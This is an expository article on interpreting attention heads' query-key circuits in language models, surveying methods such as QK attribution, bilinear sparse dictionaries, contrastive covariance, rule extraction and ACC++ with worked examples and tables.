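To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, both on its own and while adding the same features to option A or option C. They made these changes on the key side and report that the results validated the mechanism. This supplies evidence missing from the March experiments, which had shown that the features affect the answer but not that they do so by attracting attention.

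The finding holds beyond this one question. Anthropic tested the same model on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). The answer-selection heads gave higher attention scores to the correct option. In one such head, the interaction between "correct answer" features and features for needing to give an answer was far above the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Anthropic also found that refusal features can interfere with these heads when the user states a harmful purpose.

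The larger test makes it less likely that the mechanism is specific to the World War II question. However, the results are preliminary and cover only short questions that are easy for the model.

The mechanism explains how the model selects an option that it has already marked as correct, but not how it recognises that option. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war combined with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Errors in the SAE reconstructions hid the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace this step further.

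### Checking a statement

In the last group of cases, the model judges whether a statement is true. When asked to answer yes or no, it answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red".

Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the prompt. They traced back from the answers and found that "Yes" depended on "correct answer" features, which depended on a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on features for false statements about equalities, which depended on a feature for discordant statements.

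The "plausible properties" and "discordant statements" features both received strong input from banana features and general noun features on the "banana" token. This input differed little between the prompts, so it did not explain why one led to "Yes" and the other to "No".

The difference was in the heads that carried the information. One set, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried it when the colour was yellow. Another set, the discordance heads, carried it when the colour was red. In both sets, the current token's colour features interacted with banana features on the key side, but with opposite signs:

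| Colour in the query | Effect on concordance heads' attention to "banana" | Effect on discordance heads' attention to "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | raises it | lowers it |
| Red | lowers it | raises it |

The attention pattern therefore determines both where information comes from and which judgement the heads pass on. Both sets of heads read from "banana", but their OV circuits turn what they read into opposite judgements, so the result depends on which set attends. A graph with fixed attention patterns would show the two judgements but not the comparison that decided between them.

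Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt. They increased one "red" feature and decreased one "yellow" feature, changing only the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate steering strengths. In a separate test, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head reversed the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect.

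These interventions are the most complete set in the study because they link the features to the attention pattern and the heads' outputs to the answer. The banana features are less well tested because the steering changed only the colour side of the match.

The concordance heads had to be steered more strongly to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to fit, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication. This explanation is speculative, and the asymmetry could also arise if discordance heads have a larger effect on the output.

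The same heads seem to check arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", the concordance heads attend more to the second number when it is 5, and the discordance heads attend more when it is 6. The main query-side features represent numbers separated by intervals of 5. They interact with the key-side features for "5" or "6", with the same pattern of signs as in the banana example.

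Kamath and colleagues did not find clear evidence in either example that the model first computes the answer and then compares it with the statement. They note that other researchers have found consistency-checking heads in the early and middle layers of open models, which also suggests that models use separate mechanisms to check and produce answers.

This negative finding is weaker than the steering results, because an intermediate answer could be in the part of the activations that the features don't capture. The distinction between checking and computing can also be subtle. A feature for an interval of 5 between 18 and 23 already contains the missing number, so the model may avoid calculating 18 + 5 but still work out what has to be added to 18. In the banana example, the features at "banana" might already represent its usual colour.

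The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on the feature dictionary, tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. If a direction $v$ of length one is an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $v^\top W_{QK}\, v = \lambda$. When the query and key tokens both contain that direction, the attention score therefore rises if $\lambda$ is positive and falls if it is negative. The signs are what one would expect if concordance heads attend to matches and discordance heads to mismatches in general. Kamath and colleagues have not yet established which kinds of property the heads can compare, or exactly what information at the attended token the OV circuits turn into a judgement.

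## Finding the few feature pairs that matter

QK attribution explains one attention score at a time. To describe what a head does in general, researchers need to know which feature pairs matter across many texts. A dictionary of $n$ features allows $n^2$ pairs for each head. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads, even a small dictionary of 2,400 features on each side gives about 69 million pairs.

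### Variation that never reaches the pattern

Much of the variation in queries and keys has almost no effect on where a head attends. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 4, −2 and −3. The first token gets 99.7% of the attention. If the other two scores fall to −6 and −9, it gets more than 99.99%, so the head's output barely changes. An ordinary SAE trained on the keys would still use up features on that difference, because its squared-error loss doesn't account for how little the difference affects attention.

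The residual stream also carries information that only later layers use. Unless a head's matrices remove this information completely, it adds variation to the queries and keys.

### Learning which pairs to delete

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) trained dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the queries and keys. They did this in two steps on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small.

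In the first step, they trained one sparse network for queries and one for keys. Both read the normalised residual stream. One outputs the queries of all 12 heads, $\hat q$, and the other outputs the keys, $\hat k$. Leaving out the relative weights of the first three terms, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = D(\hat q, \hat k) + D(q, \hat k) + D(\hat q, k) + \lambda \Big( \sum_m f_m^{1/2} + \sum_n g_n^{1/2} \Big)$$

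Here $f_m$ and $g_n$ are the activations of the query and key features. $D$ is the KL divergence between the model's real attention pattern and the pattern that the given queries and keys produce. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

The first term is the actual goal. The next two pair each reconstruction with the model's own keys or queries, which makes early training more stable and removes an ambiguity. Applying the same rotation $R$ to all queries and keys leaves every score unchanged, since $(Rq) \cdot (Rk) = q \cdot k$, so the first term is the same whether the reconstructions match the model's real queries and keys or rotated versions of them.

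The last term favours a few strong features over many weak ones. One activation of 4 gives a penalty of 2, while four activations of 1 give a penalty of 4. The plain sum in an ordinary SAE's penalty would be 4 in both cases.

The second step selects pairs. For each head $h$, the dot product of a query feature's decoder direction and a key feature's decoder direction gives an interaction $M^{(h)}_{mn}$. Wynroe and Sharkey multiplied each interaction by a trainable mask value $\mu^{(h)}_{mn}$, which starts at one, and computed scores from the result:

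$$\hat s^{(h)}_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m\, g_n\, M^{(h)}_{mn}\, \mu^{(h)}_{mn}$$

This equation leaves out a bias term. Training again minimised the KL divergence from the real pattern, plus a penalty that pushes the mask values towards zero. The mask keeps a pair only if removing it would noticeably worsen the match to the real pattern.

Picking the largest interactions without the mask would be simpler, but it ignores how strongly features activate and whether the two features ever occur in the same text in the right order. If a query feature and a key feature never do, a model can place their directions close together without affecting its predictions. Surveys that use only the weights, such as Liu and Deng's, have the same problem.

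### How far the list shrank

The trained dictionaries had 14 to 20 active features per token on each side. Masking removed more than 99.9% of the 69 million entries, leaving 25,000 to 51,000 per layer.

That percentage is less impressive than it sounds. Between 80% and 95% of the features in the dictionaries died during training, and deleting a pair with a dead feature in it costs nothing. The last column here multiplies the live features on the two sides by the 12 heads:

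| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries with two live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | about 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | about 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | about 1,510,000 |

Dead features therefore account for roughly 98% or 99% of each table's entries before masking. Wynroe and Sharkey estimate that the mask removed 80–90% of the entries between live features, though the counts in the table imply about 90% or more.

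They suggest that so many features may have died because attention in these layers depends on surprisingly few of them. The number of live features stayed much the same when they changed the dictionary size and the learning rate, which supports this explanation. But they did nothing to revive dead features, and they think their training was probably far from optimal. Wang, Ge and colleagues later showed for attention output SAEs that a high death rate can reflect the training method as well as the model.

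An early, untuned comparison gives better evidence that most variation in the queries and keys is irrelevant. Dictionaries trained to reconstruct the queries and keys themselves needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the attention patterns comparably well.

Wynroe and Sharkey ran GPT-2 Small with the reconstructed patterns and recovered almost all of the performance lost by setting the pattern to zero. This test is lenient because, as they point out, removing one layer's pattern does relatively little harm. The reconstructed patterns also looked accurate by eye, with small errors where a head spread its attention widely.

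### Name-movers and a switch for turning heads off

Wynroe and Sharkey checked the surviving pairs against the indirect-object task in head 10.0, a name-mover, and head 10.7, which works against the correct name. The same pair was the most active in both heads. It joins a key feature for names to a query feature for prepositions and conjunctions, such as the final "to" in "John gave a drink to". Since the two heads have opposite effects on the answer, the difference must come mainly from their OV circuits.

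Another query feature that interacts strongly with the "name" key feature is active on titles that a name should follow. Head 10.0 responds to some of these query features more than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey think this may explain why the model has several seemingly redundant name-mover heads. They suggest that each head may specialise in moving names in certain contexts and do other work elsewhere.

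These pairs explain why the heads attend to names, but not why a name-mover attends more to "Mary" than to "John", because a feature for names in general doesn't distinguish the two. Ge and colleagues found more specific pairs for the same task, including one that matches on whether a name follows "and".

The mask was more helpful with a query feature that made little sense on its own. The feature was active on a large share of tokens, and the passages that activated it most had no obvious theme. One of its strongest surviving partners was a key feature active only on the token that marks the beginning of a text. Heads often attend to that token when they have nothing useful to copy, so the query feature seems to switch several heads off. That would also explain why the feature is active so often. It appears to contribute to this default attention to the beginning token, which researchers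 might have attributed to a constant bias.

Wynroe and Sharkey also sampled features at random. One pair in layer 10 joins a query feature for months to a key feature for numbers, which could help the model predict the day in a date. Most of the sampled features seemed to make sense, but many features and pairs remained opaque. They warn that people can easily see false patterns in a feature's strongest examples, and probably even more easily when interpreting two features together.

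The method also has to build the full table before shrinking it. With 100,000 features on each side, the table would have 10 billion entries for every head.

### One partner for each feature

In 2025 Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the $n^2$ table altogether. In their method, QK diagonalisation, query feature $m$ can interact only with key feature $m$. One encoder reads the head's query vector and another reads its key vector, and the score is a sum with one term for each feature:

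$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{n} a_m(q_i)\, b_m(k_j)$$

Training compares the softmax of these scores with the model's real attention pattern. It also penalises the activations on each side and their products, so that few terms are active at once.

In the simplest version, $a_m$ and $b_m$ are single numbers and each feature has rank one. Without a sparsity requirement, the singular value decomposition would be enough, because it already expresses any score as a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ such terms. The method is useful only if it needs far fewer than $d_{\text{head}}$ active features.

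Jermyn and colleagues struggled to meet that condition. They aimed for a normalised error of about 0.25 or less in the pattern, but rank-1 features rarely came close at a useful level of sparsity. In almost every variation they tried, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed pattern, regardless of dictionary size. Most of the other features were dead or almost never active when they trained on a single head. Training on all the heads in a layer together kept the other features active, but they cancelled each other out, with half raising scores and half lowering them.

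Adding features to an SAE normally reduces its error, but here it did not, even though the extra features made the dictionary less sparse. Jermyn and colleagues think the rank-1 design is probably the cause, although poor training could also be. They moved on to a version in which $a_m$ and $b_m$ are vectors whose dot product gives the feature's contribution, so that each feature can have a higher rank.

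The induction features were mostly readable, and many went beyond repeated tokens. Some handled induction on surnames, on syllables in words starting with C or K, or on words for directions.

Wynroe and Sharkey's apparent success is compatible with this result. With 20 active features on each side, their method can combine up to 400 feature pairs for one attention score, while a diagonal dictionary with 20 active features has only 20 terms. They also judged their patterns mainly by the model's performance, which can stay high when the pattern is somewhat wrong. The diagonal design has another drawback when several query features interact with the same key feature. For example, the "preposition" and "title" features both interact with the "name" feature, so a diagonal dictionary would have to merge the first two or learn the "name" feature twice.

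### Contrastive covariance

Lee and colleagues use no learned dictionary. They choose a property that might guide a head's attention, such as whether a token belongs to a category named in the question. For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ from a token that matches on this property and a key $k^-$ from one that doesn't, keeping other factors constant. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\, {k^+}^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\, {k^-}^\top\right]$$

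Each product $q k^\top$ is a $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix containing the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate. Averaging over many examples keeps the coordinate pairs that tend to vary together, and the subtraction removes the pairs whose average product is the same whether or not the property matches.

Take a head with two dimensions. The first coordinate stores the property as $c$, which is $1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the second stores something unrelated. The query is $(c, u)$, the matching key is $(c, t)$ and the other key is $(-c, t)$, where $c$ is independent of $u$ and $t$. Then

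$$\Delta C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \mathbb{E}[ut] \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & \mathbb{E}[ut] \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second coordinate drops out, however much it affects the head's attention in general.

A singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^\top$, then gives the directions that store the property in queries ($U$) and keys ($V$). Lee and colleagues estimate the property's rank as the number of top singular values needed for their squares to reach 99% of the total sum of squares.

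They first tested this on heads trained on their artificial task with two hidden variables. The head had to find which of 16 tokens had variables matching the query's and output that token's label. Each variable had 2 to 6 coordinates in heads with 8 dimensions, and 4 to 12 in heads with 16.

The method recovered the correct rank of both variables as long as they had fewer coordinates in total than the head has dimensions. When they had more, they had to share dimensions, and the estimated ranks were wrong.

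To check the recovered directions, Lee and colleagues took the keys of the correct token and another token and swapped only the parts that lie in those directions. When they did this for both variables, all the attention moved to the other token. Swapping random directions usually had a much smaller effect. The exception was when the two variables took up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because swapping that many directions replaces almost the whole key.

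### Categories and boxes in Llama

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They started with filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They built 2,000 prompts with items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, and selected the three heads that most favoured the requested items.

For each of five categories in Llama, $\Delta C$ had rank one. This may be partly due to the set-up. If the query is nearly the same whenever a prompt asks about fruit, the average of $q k^\top$ is close to the average query times the average key. The difference between two such averages has rank one whatever the head does.

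The interventions are stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues combined the five directions into one subspace and swapped the components of two keys within it, such as the keys for a fruit and an animal. This moved attention from the requested item to the other one far more than the same swap in a random subspace of equal size. Some attention stayed on the requested item, which suggests the heads also use features this method missed.

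Their second case was binding, or how a model keeps track of what belongs with what. A prompt lists nine objects in labelled boxes, as in "The apple is in Box O. The banana is in Box Z", and ends with a question about which box holds one of them. A model can find the answer by order, picking the second box because the banana came second, or by the object's identity, picking the box that goes with "banana". Previous research had found that models use both.

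Lee and colleagues isolated order and identity with different contrasts. For order, they kept the objects and the question fixed while shuffling the list, then compared the box in the matching position with the others. For identity, they changed the object in the question and compared the box that was correct before the change with the one that was correct after it. Nine heads in Llama attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. In these heads, order usually had rank 2 or 3 and identity had rank 9 or 10. The ranks levelled off as more objects were added, so they don't simply reflect the number of items in the list.

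Swapping either part of the key moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The questions in the test for order were about objects that the researchers had not used to find the subspace. They ran the same kinds of intervention on Qwen.

They also used the two subspaces to divide up a head's attention scores. They split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and whatever was left. Because the score is linear in the query, it splits in the same way:

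$$s = s_{\text{order}} + s_{\text{identity}} + s_{\text{rest}}$$

In one example, the identity subspace contributed more than the order subspace, but it also had more dimensions. The split also revealed errors that the final pattern could hide. Some of the score from the order subspace went to one wrong box, and some from the identity subspace went to another. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one the researchers remove first, so the division partly depends on that choice.

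### Pairs of directions or subspaces

The ranks in Llama are relevant to a disagreement about whether the natural unit of a QK circuit is a pair of directions, one for queries and one for keys, or a subspace with several dimensions on each side.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give evidence that a head's singular vectors can reveal the feature pairs it responds to. They added an attention head to the toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, and trained it to attend when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. A single channel of the head's singular value decomposition came to represent the pair, with the channel's two directions pointing along the two features. When they trained a head on 20 pairs in 50 dimensions, each pair had its own channel. They also proved that a head trained on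 one pair ends up with exactly these directions if the features are spread evenly through the space. When they made the spread as uneven as in GPT-2, the match was weaker but still good, with an average cosine similarity above 0.75.

They couldn't observe the features directly in real models, so they tested a prediction. If channels align with features, only a few channels should explain why a head prefers one token to the others. In heads from the indirect-object circuit of Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four channels were typically enough, and the number fell during training. The sparsity disappeared when they randomly rotated the channel directions, so it can't be explained by a few channels being much stronger than the rest. Some of the weakest channels made the largest contributions.

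Their method can undercount the channels that matter, because it takes the fewest contributions whose sum reaches the total. If four channels contribute 4, 3, −2 and −2, the total is 3 and the first channel reaches it alone, although all four affect the result. The evidence from language models is also limited to one task and to heads already known to matter for it.

Other researchers doubt that pairs are enough. Jermyn and colleagues turned to higher-rank features when rank-1 features failed. Luger and colleagues suspect that no sum of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head well. They guess that most units may have a rank between 2 and 6, which would still be manageable, but that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

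One can always write a subspace as a list of pairs, so the disagreement is about whether the individual pairs mean anything. In Lee and colleagues' artificial task they did, because each variable's coordinates were independent and the trained head treated them separately when it had enough dimensions. The order of nine boxes has only two or three dimensions available, so each position can't have its own, and a single direction gives only part of the information about a box's position. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella allow for such cases by accepting that some features may occupy a small subspace.

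The choice of unit also changes how complicated a head appears. Just as an output dictionary splits copying into many features, a rank-1 dictionary may have to represent a general matching rule one token or group of tokens at a time. This may partly explain why Jermyn and colleagues found about 1,000 induction features. But a high rank alone doesn't show that a subspace is the better description, since separate readable matches can also produce a high rank, as Kamath and colleagues found in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt.

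### More matches than dimensions

Both descriptions have problems if there is superposition inside a head's query-key space, meaning the head has more matches to make than the space has dimensions.

Suppose a head with two dimensions has to match five query features with five key features. It can arrange each set as a pentagon, with every query feature pointing the same way as its matching key feature. If a correct match scores 10, the two neighbouring key features score about 3.1 and the other two about −8.1. With one token for each key feature, the softmax still gives the correct token 99.8% of the attention. The interference barely affects the head's attention, but it makes the table of interactions misleading, because ten of the 25 entries are positive without reflecting any real match.

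The singular value decomposition can't recover the five matches either. It gives only two channels, and their directions are arbitrary because this arrangement weights every direction in the plane equally. A learned dictionary can have more features than dimensions, so in principle it could find all five.

When Franco, Loughridge and Crovella gave their toy head more feature pairs than dimensions, most channels still lined up with features, but the least important features had to share channels. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can limit this kind of interference by dividing the matches among many small heads, as long as each head keeps enough dimensions.

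Nobody knows how common this kind of superposition is in large models, and it can be hard to recognise. For example, in the Claude 3.5 Haiku head that Luger and colleagues think has a single function, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never activates together with the key feature for a sentiment task. Features that never activate together could be close in the head's space because they play the same role or only because overlapping saves room, so closeness alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

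### Choosing the property by hand

Contrastive covariance doesn't require training a dictionary, so it avoids the errors of an imperfect one, but it can find only what researchers think to look for. Wynroe and Sharkey found a query feature that makes heads attend to the start of the text, though they weren't looking for it. With Lee and colleagues' method, they would have had to suspect that the feature existed and then build examples with and without it.

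The examples also need to differ in the chosen property and as little else as possible. This is feasible for boxes in a fixed template, but in ordinary text, words for fruit differ from other words in many ways. Anything that regularly accompanies the property will end up in the recovered subspace.

Even a clean contrast may not isolate the units the model itself uses. In the artificial task, the method correctly recovered each variable as the researchers had defined it, but the head had split the variables into separate coordinates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest decomposing the query-key space without choosing properties in advance. They expect this to be difficult because the components would have different ranks, and because several of them might make a head attend to the same token, which would make them hard to tell apart.

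## Competition between positions in the softmax

QK attribution splits an attention score exactly. However, a head reads from tokens in proportion to its attention weights, and each weight depends on the scores at every position the head can see. In the earlier worked example, position A scored 3.0 and position B scored −0.8, so A received about 98% of the attention. If the text also contained a position C that scored 3.0, A's share would fall to about 49%, although every feature contribution at A would be unchanged.

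Scores can also change without affecting the attention pattern. A feature pair that adds the same amount at every position may rank first in every list of contributions, yet it cancels out in the softmax. Liu and Deng averaged the interactions between features in each layer's heads and found that the totals were negative in nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B but strongly positive in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B. Each head's weights add up to one whatever the sign of its scores, so the negative totals don't mean that Llama's heads attend less.

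To explain why a head attended to one token, researchers therefore also need to know why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues' tool computes contributions at every position, but they acknowledge that it can't yet pick out the important inhibitory effects automatically.

### Why A and not B

The question "why did the head attend to A and not B?" has an exact answer in terms of features. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

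$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

Each score is a sum over feature pairs, so the difference is too. In the worked example, the pairs contribute as follows:

| Feature pair | Contribution at A | Contribution at B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 with key 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Query 1 with key 2 | −0.6 | −2.4 | 1.8 |
| Query 2 with key 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Query 2 with key 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
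| Total | 3.0 | −0.8 | 3.8 |

Query feature 1 paired with key feature 2 lowers A's score but lowers B's by more, which makes this pair the second-largest reason the head attends more to A than to B. Query feature 2 paired with key feature 2 raises A's score but raises B's by more, so it favours B.

Adding position C changes none of these differences. A's share of the attention halves, but A still gets about 45 times as much attention as B, since $e^{3.8}$ is about 45. Only a comparison with C explains why A's share fell. If C has the same features as A, every difference between them is zero, and the head attends to both equally.

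When a head can attend to 1,000 tokens, each token can be compared with 999 others, and most of these comparisons don't matter. In the indirect-object task, the obvious comparison for "Mary" is "John". The first token of the text, which heads often attend to by default, is another frequent competitor.

### Rules for output features

A shift in attention matters only if it changes what the head writes. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, combined the QK and OV circuits to write rules for when a feature in a head's output is active. For an output feature with encoder direction $u$, they computed two numbers from the weights:

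$$\text{value}(k) = u^\top W_V\, d_k, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_{QK}\, d_k$$

The value score measures how much the output feature gains when the head attends to a token with input feature $k$. The attention score here is the interaction between a query feature $q$ and a key feature $k$, before multiplying by their activations.

Under a skip-gram rule, the output feature is active if $k$ occurs somewhere in the text and $q$ occurs at the current token. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small follows the rule "If … then". The key feature for "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its interaction with the query feature for "then" is 0.132. As a result, a head at "then" tends to attend back to "If" and activate the output feature.

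In an absence rule, a distractor draws attention away from $k$ and suppresses the output feature. Another first-layer feature is normally active at "com" in web addresses, where the head attends to "://". The presence of "twitter" in the text suppresses this feature. The query feature for "com" interacts more strongly with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079). The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, so it barely opposes the output feature directly and must suppress it mainly by taking attention from "://".

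One position can turn off an output feature just by taking attention away from another. Suppose a feature would receive 2.0 from position A at full attention, receives nothing from other positions, and has a bias of −1. When A has 98% of the attention, the feature's activation is about 0.96. If position C takes about half of that attention, the input to the ReLU drops to about −0.01 and the feature turns off.

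A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. The softmax can produce this effect if a head divides its attention between the repeated word and the first token. If each "games" scores the same as the first token and other tokens score far lower, one occurrence gets half the attention, two get two thirds, and three get three quarters. A feature that activates only when this share passes a threshold between a half and two thirds would then detect "at least two" occurrences. Other counting rules can compare two counts, with one kind of token promoting the output feature and another suppressing it. The researchers isolated only a few counting rules and did not measure how common they are.

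### How well the rules predict features

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small. For the heads' inputs, they used an existing residual-stream SAE, whose 24,576 features form about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. For each output feature, they kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and paired each key feature with the 100 query features that interact with it most strongly. They ranked these 10,000 pairs in two ways, by multiplying the value score by the interaction strength and by using gradients to estimate how much each pair affected the output feature on a small sample of text.

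They sampled 100 output features per head and used the skip-gram rules to predict whether each was active. They predicted "active" if any rule matched, meaning that its query feature was active at the current token and its key feature was active there or earlier. Half of the test passages were those where the output feature was most active, and the other half were random passages where it was off.

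The researchers measured precision (the share of predicted activations that were real), recall (the share of real activations that the rules predicted), and F1, which combines the two. Adding rules improved the approximation, and about 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Choosing rules by gradient gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. F1 was generally lower in later layers, where features also needed more rules.

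Many of the rules in a list of 100 can be similar. For example, one feature for vehicles has rules such as "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat", and any one of them is enough to activate it.

The test is lenient, because predicting "active" every time would give an F1 of 0.67. Random passages also seldom resemble the ones that activate a feature, so they rarely expose rules that are too broad. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours recall over precision.

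The skip-gram test also does not account for competition, because it counts a matching pair no matter how much attention other tokens receive. A link to Twitter would be a false positive for the web-address feature, but a random sample contains few such links. The F1 score can therefore be good even if distractors matter a great deal when they appear.

To look for absence rules, the researchers took the strongest skip-gram rule for each output feature and searched for a distractor, which is a key feature that interacts more strongly with the same query feature and has a negative value score. The share of first-layer features with a distractor is over a quarter according to the paper's abstract, but over a third according to its introduction. The share grows in later layers, and most features across the model have a distractor.

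These shares are calculated from the weights, and a rule counts if just one of the 24,576 input features qualifies as its distractor, even if that feature rarely occurs in the same text as the rule. Friedman and colleagues therefore also checked real text, where between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule contained its distractor. The output feature was less active on average in those examples.

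They then added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of passages that matched a first-layer rule. The output feature weakened as they added more copies. This is direct evidence that distractors suppress features, though part of the drop could come from adding any words, because every added token takes some attention and moves the rest of the text to later positions.

### Attracting attention and being copied

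The search starts with the key features that have the highest value scores, which assumes that the features that attract a head's attention are also the ones it copies. Friedman and colleagues give a counterexample in which an output feature is active whenever the previous token is an adjective. In this case, positional features determine where the head attends, and features for the word's meaning determine what it copies.

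In induction, too, the feature that attracts attention can differ from the one the head copies. In GPT-2 Small's head 5.1, a key-side feature for "the previous token was Web" attracts attention, and the head copies "M". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that select an answer attend to an option because of "correct answer" features and copy its letter. In cases like these, a search that starts with value scores can find the copied feature and miss the one that attracted attention, although there is some evidence that where a head attends and what it copies are linked.

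The assumption is safer in the first layer, where each token's vector contains little besides the token and its position. The rules work less well in later layers, perhaps partly because the assumption fails there. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input features themselves may also be a reason.

Each rule also uses only one feature per token. "If" and "then" might match strongly while their positions interact negatively when the words are far apart. Whether the head attends to "If" would depend on the balance between these two effects, which a rule with one pair of features can't express.

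### Attention-causal communication

Another way to explain attention is to identify what would have to be removed for a head to stop attending to a token. One line of work does this using the channels of the head's singular value decomposition.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split attention scores in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task into contributions from channels. They discarded the largest set of channels whose contributions summed to zero or less, which often left only two or three. This method explained the score rather than the attention weight, and they excluded cases where a head attended to the first token.

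In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) study attention patterns with a method called ACC. According to their slides, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace that caused a head to attend to a token. If those components had not written into that subspace, the head would not have attended to that token. They call what a component writes into the subspace a signal.

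The softmax is nonlinear, so they replaced it with a linear measure called relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the others. For a head that can see $m$ positions,

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{k \neq j} s_{ik}$$

A position's relative attention is always positive if the position gets more than an equal share, $1/m$, of the attention. Relative attention splits into contributions as a score does. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also used it in their work on singular vectors.

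The average gives every competitor equal importance, while the softmax gives most importance to the strongest. In the example with A, B and C, A's relative attention is 1.9. If B's score falls from −0.8 to −10.8, A's relative attention rises to 6.9, but its share of the attention only rises from 49% to 50%. By this measure, whatever lowered B's score would appear to have a large effect, although B was already receiving very little attention.

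Even so, Franco and Crovella used ACC to find signals in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B that help explain why heads attend to the first token. They call these control signals, and they also describe a surprising degree of coordination across heads.

### ACC++

Franco and colleagues replaced relative attention with the actual attention weight in their 2026 method, ACC++. It works in five steps:

1. Choose a head and a token to which it attends strongly.
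2. Split the residual stream by component and by channel. Every combination of the two is a candidate signal.
3. Compute how much each candidate contributes to the score at every position.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax.
5. Remove candidates from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

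For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero), the second step produces more than 7,000 candidates. ACC++ searches the query and key sides separately. On the key side, it removes a candidate from every token the head can see, so a signal that contributes equally everywhere has no effect.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing a nonlinear output among its inputs. If a candidate contributes $c_k$ to the score at position $k$, its attribution for the attended position $j$ is

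$$\text{IG} = \int_0^1 p_j(t) \left( c_j - \sum_k p_k(t)\, c_k \right) dt, \qquad p(t) = \text{softmax}(t\, s)$$

Here $s$ contains the head's real scores at all positions. The bracketed term compares what the candidate adds at $j$ with its attention-weighted average across positions. The integral sums this effect as the scores grow from zero, where attention is uniform, to their real values.

The candidates' attributions add up to the attention weight minus an equal share. For position A, that total is 0.48 when B is the only competitor and 0.16 when C is present, so the attributions reflect competition between positions, which score contributions do not. With only two positions, each attribution is proportional to the difference between the candidate's contributions at those positions, as in the last column of the table above.

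The explanation depends on the threshold, which is $2.5/m$ for the indirect-object task, so with 16 visible tokens the attention weight has to fall below about 0.16. Franco and colleagues chose this value from the distribution of attention weights and acknowledge having no principled rule for setting it. A multiple lower than 2.5 gives a larger explanation. The method also ranks candidates only once, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

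The threshold concerns attention to one token and doesn't specify which other tokens should receive the attention it loses. ACC++ therefore explains why a head attended to "Mary" rather than to the alternatives as a group. Explaining why it attended to "Mary" rather than "John" in particular still requires comparing the two scores.

### Results on the indirect-object task

To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with components that directly affect the answer, explains where the heads among them attended, and repeats the process for the earlier heads that supplied the signals. On the indirect-object task, its graphs were much smaller than those from the original ACC:

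| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

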